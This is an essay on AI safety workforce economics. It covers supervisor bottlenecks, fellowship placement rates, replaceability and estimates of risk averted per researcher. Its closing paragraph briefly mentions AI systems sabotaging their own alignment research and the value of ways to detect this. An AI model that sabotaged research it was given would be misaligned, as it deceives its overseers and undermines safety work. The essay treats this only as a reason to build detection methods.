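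A simple model shows how juniors can be left out of a well-funded field. Let $S$ be the number of seniors, $s$ the number of juniors each can supervise, $J$ the number of capable juniors, $F$ the yearly funding and $c$ the yearly cost of a researcher. The number of people at work is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{F}{c},\; S + \min(J,\, sS)\right)$$

Suppose the field has 200 seniors who can each supervise four people, 2,000 capable juniors, and enough money for 4,000 salaries. It can employ only 1,000 people, the 200 seniors and 800 juniors, so 1,200 juniors are left out. Another junior or another million dollars would not raise that total, but another senior would raise it by five, the senior and four juniors. If better tools let each senior supervise six people, the field could employ 400 more, as many as if it had recruited 80 more seniors.

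The shortage can ease as juniors gain experience. If 5% of the 800 employed juniors became able to supervise each year, there would be 40 more seniors and room for 200 more people each year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an organisation that refuses to train anyone makes its own shortage worse.

Internal limits on staff numbers are another obstacle besides supervision, and they stopped some large organisations that had enough capacity to grow. AI companies also have jobs putting safety methods into commercial models, where a change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of software engineering experience, so the companies mostly fill those jobs with engineers they already employ, and a shortage of people to do it does little to help new graduates get hired.

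### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Teichman's study updates *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which MATS published in May 2024. The earlier study sorted researchers into three types, based on 31 interviews. Iterators design and run experiments quickly, using each result to decide what to try next. Connectors use theory to decide which experiments and research agendas are worth pursuing. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

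| Type | Example given in 2024 | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind | High at most organisations | Still high, but employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years |
| Connector | Paul Christiano | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
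| Amplifier | Most staff at MATS | High at organisations approaching 20 staff | Rising |

The two studies use "Connector" slightly differently. The 2024 study used it for someone who links theory with experiments, while Teichman uses it for people who create entirely new research paradigms. It is easier to agree that the field will need more people who create paradigms than that it will need more theorists, so the wording may explain some of the apparent rise in demand.

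The low demand for Connectors in 2024 was also only weak evidence that they weren't valuable. Most small organisations grew out of one Connector's ideas, and the founder wanted help pursuing them. One interviewee, asked about hiring another person with big ideas, said the ideas "would have to be really good". Employers don't advertise for people to found new organisations, and the sample didn't include people who might start one. Teichman suggests that training someone who sets a new agenda may be worth more to the field than training someone to work on an existing one.

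That doesn't mean most people with new ideas should start organisations. yams and colleagues thought the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, who often contribute little until they have spent a long time testing their ideas against other people's. In early 2024 funders also preferred that independent researchers work on a few established directions. The number of people working on neglected agendas doesn't show whether someone is a promising founder or should first spend two years on another person's project.

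### What employers expect from automation

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to take over much of the routine work of running experiments. They had found that experienced engineers got more from AI tools than juniors did, because the experienced engineers noticed when the tools' code was badly designed. Juniors more often accepted it, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Employers therefore expected automation to raise the standard for new hires and make it more valuable to know which questions are worth asking.

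Such forecasts deserve caution. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree, and Teichman told a commenter that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the earlier report held up. But events in 2026 have made this forecast more plausible. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution.

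At least one employer is already recruiting senior people without requiring a background in machine learning. In November 2026, Anthropic invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to spend between six weeks and six months on AI research, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year (*Anthropic Residency*, 2026). Anthropic's reason is that framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often have those skills already.

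Hiring from other fields could eventually relieve the shortage of supervisors. At first, even an eminent physicist will need some of a mentor's time, because Anthropic's researchers will outline a problem for each resident and a mentor will meet with them regularly. Students take a risk if they start a five-year doctorate mainly to become fast experimenters, because employers expect to need fewer junior people for that work before the doctorate is finished.

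### Managers, operations staff and security specialists

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed roughly three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. She found that research managers were especially hard to hire. They don't need to be great researchers, and some people who plan to do research could achieve more by managing researchers.

Senior operations staff are scarce too. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but a head of operations usually needs both long experience and some commitment to AI safety. Zurek heard that most candidates have only one of the two. An unfilled post can keep an organisation from growing, so a good head of operations may allow it to hire several more researchers.

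Readers questioned Zurek's related claim that there are almost no pools of experienced candidates for field-building jobs outside the AI safety community. She told one of them that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles seldom mention field-building. Another reader still disagreed, suspecting that the field was looking in the wrong places, since the environmental movement has built organisations for more than a century and the Sierra Club alone has about four million members. Both could be right, since there could be many experienced organisers and employers could still struggle to find them without knowing which job titles to search for.

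AI security is short of people for other reasons. AI companies asked for information security skills in nearly half of their jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board, and very few training programmes teach them. A newer programme is M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, which *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) added in November. Zurek warns that the need may change as AI models get better at security work. These vacancies don't show that alignment is understaffed, because protecting a model from thieves is a different job from making it pursue the right goals.

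Grantmakers are also scarce, and several kinds of shortage can exist at once. But the reports of these shortages partly share sources. Zurek, who had been around AI safety for only four months, warns that many of her sources are outdated or unreliable. She relied heavily on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving for one section and on MATS and Ryan Kidd, who directed Teichman's study, for the others. Kidd had also told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in field-building would come from targeting Amplifiers. The agreement between Zurek and MATS that the field needs more managers therefore rests partly on the same interviews.

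### More fellows than the field seems able to hire

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is more than the field's current technical staff, which number about 1,700 on the highest plausible estimate based on McAleese's count. If four fifths of the fellows took full-time jobs in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. But even a field of 1,700 would add only about 680 people if it grew by 40%.

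Some of the difference must come from how fellows are counted. Some fellows work on policy, some programmes are part-time, and some people complete more than one fellowship. But unless the field is growing much faster than anyone has measured, most fellows can't be moving straight into new technical safety jobs.

The usual estimate is nevertheless that about four fifths stay in the field. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* also found that about 80% stayed, based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Clay considers this a rough figure because he worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety.

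The 80% figure is weak evidence, and the sample probably makes it too high. Clay found only people who mention a fellowship on their profiles, and guessed that they make up between a third and a half of the total. People who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship. In the extreme case where 80% of the people he found had stayed and everyone he missed had left, the true share would be between 27% and 40%.

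Surveys of former fellows have a similar weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (MATS, 2026) treats the answers of 123 alumni as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful alumni were more likely to respond. "AI safety" can also be a loose label. In MATS's 2024 survey, three alumni described their work as AI capabilities, including two on the Anthropic team that does the first and largest stage of training its models.

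None of these figures measures how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Clay calls this number the "golden egg" and hadn't found a way to measure it. The MATS survey gives some indication of what fellowships change. In it, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a better résumé may mainly help one candidate get a job that another would have done.

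### Why employers reject people while asking for more

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's research, but MATS accepts more. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 804 of the 2,203 applicants to its summer 2026 programme reached the last stage, mentors ranked 189 as people they might take, and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Applicants interested in theory were only slightly less likely to receive offers than those interested in experiments (5.2% against 6.4%), though many chose both.

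Low acceptance rates exaggerate the number of people turned away, because the same person often applies to several programmes. Someone who applies to five and gets into one counts as four rejections. The rates also include people with no realistic chance. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), based on rejection letters from about 20 organisations, distinguishes between near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and long shots. The shortage of supervisors explains why programmes reject near misses, but not why they reject long shots.

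Zurek reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that selectors found too few good candidates. MATS, by contrast, seems to have had more good candidates than places. Its mentors ranked 63 people who ended up on the waiting list, half as many as received an offer.

Applicants complain that the process wastes their time and tells them little. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records one person's unsuccessful application to MATS, which took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors. If each of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 had spent five hours, the total would be more than five working years. Most of the rejection letters advised people to apply again, whether or not they had come close to being accepted. Several recommended introductory courses, which can be frustrating for someone who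 has already taken them. One of Zurek's readers complained that most opportunities are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to the whole world are for technical people.

Employers say they can't risk guessing which applicants will do well, because a poor hire takes up supervisors' time. Sending a detailed letter to every rejected applicant takes staff time and can create legal risks. Employers also told Teichman that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

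Each employer has reason to be cautious, but caution doesn't guarantee accurate selection. MATS (2026) analysed five cohorts and, in the three where it tested this, found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Coding test scores predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. The comparison includes only people who were admitted, so the test may still help screen out weak applicants. Among strong applicants, though, luck probably decides many cases. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an applicant couldn't have done the work, and this includes whoever was next in line for an offer.

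### Replaceability in a worked example

If the next applicant could have done the work, the person chosen adds less than the work is worth. Comparing two newcomers shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose a junior researcher takes a contested safety job and does one unit of useful work a year. The runner-up would have done 0.9 units in the same job, so the employer gains 0.1. The runner-up also has a 20% chance of finding another safety job that would have stayed empty and doing 0.9 units there, which adds 0.18 on average. The junior researcher therefore adds an average of 0.28 units a year to the field.

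Now suppose that a senior researcher joins from outside the field and supervises four juniors who would otherwise not have been hired. Each junior does one unit of work a year instead of the 0.25 they would have managed alone, a total gain of 3 units. The senior also does 0.5 units of their own research, which brings the gain to 3.5. But there is a 25% chance that the employer would have found an equally good supervisor that year, so the expected gain is about 2.6 units, roughly nine times what the junior adds.

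All of these inputs are invented. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Junior adds | Senior adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| The employer would have left the junior's place empty | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| The runner-up is sure to find another safety job that would have stayed empty | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| The employer had a 75% chance of finding another supervisor | 0.28 | 0.9 |
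| The senior gives up safety research worth 1.5 units, which nobody else takes over | 0.28 | 1.1 |

A junior researcher can therefore add as much as a senior one who leaves good research to become a manager. The junior's value depends mostly on whether someone else would have taken the place. Applicants can't see the waiting list, but they can ask an employer how long the job has been open and whether a second candidate was good enough to hire.

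The example covers only one year and leaves out what the junior learns. A junior who can supervise four people after three years becomes much more valuable, although the runner-up might have developed just as well. The senior's advantage also depends on having four good juniors to hire and enough work for them. If AI agents soon run most of the experiments, a senior may need only one junior, and would add more through their own research and less by enabling the organisation to take on other people.

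## Estimates of what one researcher adds

The example of the junior and senior researcher measured what they added in units of work. Several people have tried to go further and estimate how much one person's work lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. With logarithmic returns, the answer depends on three numbers:

$$\text{risk averted} = \frac{p\,s}{N \ln 2}$$

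Here $p$ is the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe, $s$ is the share of that risk that doubling the field's effort would remove, and $N$ is the size of the field. If $p$ is 10%, $s$ is 5% and $N$ is 1,000, one more career lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 7 in a million.

### Dividing by the head count

The most common mistake is to treat the average value of a researcher as the value of the next one. In 2022, someone considering a career in AI safety published a table of its expected value under different beliefs about AI. For scenarios where AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter, they assumed the alignment field had a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided that by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each would be credited with a 100-in-a-million chance of averting disaster.

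A reader objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have. If returns are logarithmic from the first researcher onwards, the 10% equals $k \ln 1{,}000$, and the next person adds

$$\frac{k}{N} = \frac{0.10}{1{,}000 \times \ln 1{,}000} \approx 14 \text{ in a million}$$

The average per researcher overstates what one more researcher adds by a factor of $\ln 1{,}000$, or about seven. The true figure depends on how much the early researchers achieved. If 500 people would have had an 8% chance of success, the next person adds 29 in a million. The table's author accepted the objection and added a correction based on how much the field would lose if it were half the size.

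The table's author had also argued that newcomers who don't know how good they will be should expect to contribute the mean, which is higher than the median because a few people do most of the good. That is correct about differences in talent, but even a newcomer of average talent adds less than the field's average contribution, because earlier researchers took the best opportunities.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* made the same mistake in April 2026. Its middle estimate gives five years of research a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by 5%, with about 500 billion years of human life at stake. That is 12.5 billion years of life for the whole field, or a million for each year of work by one of its 2,500 researchers. Logarithmic returns would reduce the million to about 130,000. The calculation also leaves out the chance of extinction, so the 5% has to mean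 five percentage points. If it means a twentieth of a 10% risk, the 130,000 falls to 13,000 years of life, or about 320 lives.

### Microdooms

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A model from 2023 assumed that 350 people worked on AI safety, that 100,000 would be ideal, and that going from nobody to the ideal would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. With logarithmic returns, one more career averts

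$$\frac{0.20}{350 \times \ln 100{,}000} \approx 50 \text{ microdooms}$$

With eight billion people alive, one microdoom is worth 8,000 lives, so the career would save about 400,000.

A companion model assumes that the same 350 people together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. Its median researcher averts 31 microdooms. The mean is 286 (10% divided by 350), which is higher than the figure for a 90th-percentile researcher. The first model implies almost the same total for the existing 350 people, so its answer is nearly six times lower only because it estimates the effect of adding one more researcher rather than the average effect.

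The field size of 350 people is a 2023 figure. With the other inputs unchanged, the first model gives 29 microdooms for a field of 600 and 6 for a field of 3,000.

### A deliberately sceptical estimate

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) gives a far lower figure. Its author, a first-year university student deciding between AI safety and earning money to donate, used sceptical inputs to find a minimum.

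| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed by each doubling of effort | 5% |
| The student's output before very capable AI arrives | 1.7 quality-adjusted years, from 3.6 years of work |
| The field's total effort | About 15,000 quality-adjusted years |
| Chance that nobody equally good would have filled the role | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |

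Multiplying these inputs gives 0.018 microdooms, or about 1,700 lives. At $4,000 per life saved through a good charity, that is worth $6.6 million. The student's calculator gives $13.6 million, so it must include something missing from the description. After allowing for the chance that AI makes ordinary charity redundant, the student concluded that a donor would need to give $5.1 million a year to do as much good.

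In microdooms, this estimate is about 2,700 times lower than the 2023 one. Each doubling removes 0.04 percentage points of risk here, compared with 1.2 in the 2023 estimate, which accounts for a factor of 32. The difference in one person's share of the total effort accounts for another factor of 25, and replaceability accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3.

The factor of 32 came from an error. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and one of its members replied that its 2022 estimate was 25%. With that figure, each doubling removes 1.25 points, almost the same as in the 2023 model. The student added a warning to the post but changed nothing else, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

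### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 7 microdooms calculated at the beginning of the section and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Microdooms averted by one more career | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.38% to 25% | 0.3 to 18 | 66 |
| Share of risk removed per doubling | 0.1% to 10% | 0.14 to 14 | 100 |
| Size of the field | 3,000 to 600 | 2.4 to 12 | 5 |

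The 0.38% is the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 estimated by superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), and the 25% is Samotsvety's estimate for a slightly different outcome. Both at least come from people who make forecasts regularly, unlike the figures for the effect of doubling the field's effort. The 10% is the top of a range that one forum commenter suggested, and the 0.1% is invented to represent someone who thinks today's research will hardly apply to superhuman AI.

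Tractability therefore affects the estimate most, followed by the chance of catastrophe and then the number of researchers. With all three inputs at their most pessimistic, a whole career saves about 15 of the people now alive, as many as a donor could save with roughly $60,000. With all three at their most optimistic, it saves about 480,000.

Karnofsky objected to such calculations in 2011, when he was at GiveWell. He argued that people should combine a rough estimate with what they already know about how much good most projects do, and that a very high estimate is more likely to contain a large error. Suppose someone knows from experience that projects typically differ by a factor of ten, and calculates that one project is 10,000 times as good as usual, but the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the differences and the errors are both normally distributed on a logarithmic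 scale, that person's median estimate should now be that the project is only about six times as good as usual.

### Counting quality-adjusted years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that don't estimate the chance of catastrophe at all. They measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as a full-time year of work done now, by a research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as robustness to hostile inputs. The expected number per participant is

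$$e\,a \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, y(t)\, d(t)\, m(t)\; dt$$

where $e$ converts a type of researcher into scientists, $a$ is ability, $h$ is time spent on research, $r$ is relevance, $y$ is productivity, $d$ is a discount for later work and $m$ is the chance of still being in AI. A professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. The benefit of a programme is the difference between the totals with and without it.

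| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate researchers | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Atlas, a fellowship for school pupils | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates that one scientist produces 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) in a year, because its model assumes ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant. A reader who checked the code couldn't find the tenfold ability assumption, since every ability setting was one. A companion model estimates that a $5,200 social event at a conference produces 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, mostly because the event reached many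 professors cheaply and the modellers assumed that some would shift their research very slightly towards safety.

In the models, research also loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so one research year now is worth about six done eight years from now. The stated reason is that new fields grow exponentially and the earliest work is the most neglected. Multiplying these results by a separate neglectedness score would therefore count neglectedness twice.

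### What society should spend

The economist Charles Jones approached the problem from the other direction, by asking how much a country should be willing to pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies will spend to save one life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the model, spending $x$ lowers the risk to

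$$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\, e^{-\alpha x}\right]$$

In the baseline, Jones assumes that the initial risk $\delta_0$ is 1% over ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it ($\varphi$ = 0.5). The effectiveness $\alpha$ is set so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If only people now alive count, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then drew the inputs at random ten million times. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them, and in a third it was zero.

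The baseline recommendation, to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, costs more than it is worth. It would cost about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version appears to count the cost of just one of the ten years. If all ten are counted and the other inputs stay the same, optimal spending is zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer to one question in a large survey of AI researchers, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. The model therefore still supports heavy spending, but only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed.

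One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, roughly 160 times the $1.8 billion that philanthropic funders expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Including company and government spending would narrow the gap somewhat. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, estimated that AI safety was underfunded by a factor of more than 1,000. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that all American investment in AI was only about 1% of GDP, and that the country spent between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on climate change. He also doubts that economists can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, since many proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI.

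In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make the related argument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without any appeal to the distant future.

None of this shows that one more researcher is worth a great deal. In Jones's baseline, the first extra $1 billion averts about 0.12 microdooms, around 400 times less than the 2023 model's estimate for a single career. His curve includes no cheap early opportunities, whereas under logarithmic returns the first efforts are extremely valuable. Society could be spending far too little even if the next researcher would barely change the risk.

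### Safety work that does little or does harm

The estimates of risk averted assume that safety work helps. A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* said its biggest omission was the possibility that safety work does harm, and believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, which barely weakens the case for safety work. But if harmful work does three times as much damage as useful work does good, a 25% chance of harm cancels the expected benefit.

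A small speed-up in AI progress can outweigh a lot of alignment research. Suppose the field will have put in 8,000 researcher-years by the time very capable AI arrives, and that this total is growing by 25% a year. If AI arrives a day earlier, the field loses about five researcher-years of work. A project that took one researcher-year and sped up AI's arrival by more than about five hours would therefore do net harm, unless it was much more useful than average. Most projects probably don't speed up AI's arrival, but a method that makes models more obedient and therefore more profitable could.

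Raising the alarm can backfire too. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has repeated physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that worry about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger thought people in effective altruism had hardly grappled with this, though he didn't say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad. Safety research can also give decision-makers false confidence, particularly when researchers have careers and employers to protect.

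Other work has little effect because a company would have done it anyway. If a company would have built the same filter six months later, the researcher's contribution is having it six months sooner. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* covers which alignment problems commercial incentives will solve and which they won't. A commercial incentive is a reason to expect companies to do the same work, but they may do it too late or only well enough to sell the product.

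### Whether alignment is the best use of the next person

Critch doubted that alignment was the best place for the next researcher, even if the work succeeded. In a discussion of his March 2021 essay on how multiple AI systems could together cause a catastrophe, he complained that whenever he said alignment wasn't the most valuable work at the margin, people took him to mean that nobody should do it. He thought research on systems of multiple AIs was necessary and neglected, and he wanted people worried about catastrophe to have more ways to contribute.

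Christiano replied that he considered alignment among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI, but wasn't claiming it was the most important thing to work on. He supported many other ways of helping society cope, though computational social choice, which Critch had rated very highly, wouldn't be near the top of his list. He was mainly objecting to arguments he thought were wrong, including Critch's earlier claim that some kinds of alignment research did little for humanity's survival.

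Critch and Christiano both thought that some people should work on each problem, but they disagreed about where the next researcher should go. The answer can change as the number of people working on each problem changes. By 2025, research on groups of AIs was less neglected, which weakens Critch's argument from neglect but not his argument from importance. Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, guessed that technical researchers would do more good on alignment, other things being equal. He also guessed that, for most individuals, this difference mattered less than which topic interested them more.

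### When AI systems do the research

Counting only people leaves out the AI systems that now share the work. Let $H$ be the number of human researchers, $A$ the amount of AI labour measured in researchers, and $q$ the share of that labour that people can trust enough to use. With logarithmic returns, progress is

$$P = k \ln(H + qA)$$

One more person doing ordinary research adds $k/(H + qA)$. Suppose there are 1,000 people ($H$) and AI labour equivalent to another 9,000 ($A$), of which 20% is usable ($q$). The effective total is 2,800, so a newcomer adds about 36% as much as they would without AI. If all the AI labour were usable, the newcomer would add only 10% as much.

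Someone who makes AI labour more usable could add much more. If a new way to check AI's research raised $q$ from 20% to 21%, it would add the equivalent of 90 researchers, worth about 32 times what one ordinary researcher added before AI labour was available.

If AI instead needs people to direct it, and each person can direct AI labour equivalent to four researchers, a newcomer brings five researchers' worth of work to a field that has also become five times as productive. The gain cancels out, as extra funding did in the square-root model. It remains if alignment needs a known amount of work, because the newcomer then does five times as much of it.

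Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labour is already substantial, at least on capabilities. METR thought AI was probably behind most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Developers can often test a capabilities improvement by running a benchmark, so they can use a large share of that labour. Alignment has no agreed measure of success, so AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

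The student's estimate is a small example of unusable AI labour. The student used Claude to find sources and probably never checked the figure that was wrong by a factor of 33. Claude made the calculation much quicker, but noticing the mistake took someone who knew Samotsvety's forecasts.

The value of another researcher also depends on when AI systems start doing alignment work. If they supply 100,000 researcher-years of it shortly before anyone needs the solution, a routine experiment from 2026 will be a negligible part of the total, and an AI could probably repeat it in an afternoon. Early human work keeps more of its value if it changes what those systems do, for example by giving people a reliable way to tell when an AI is sabotaging its own research.
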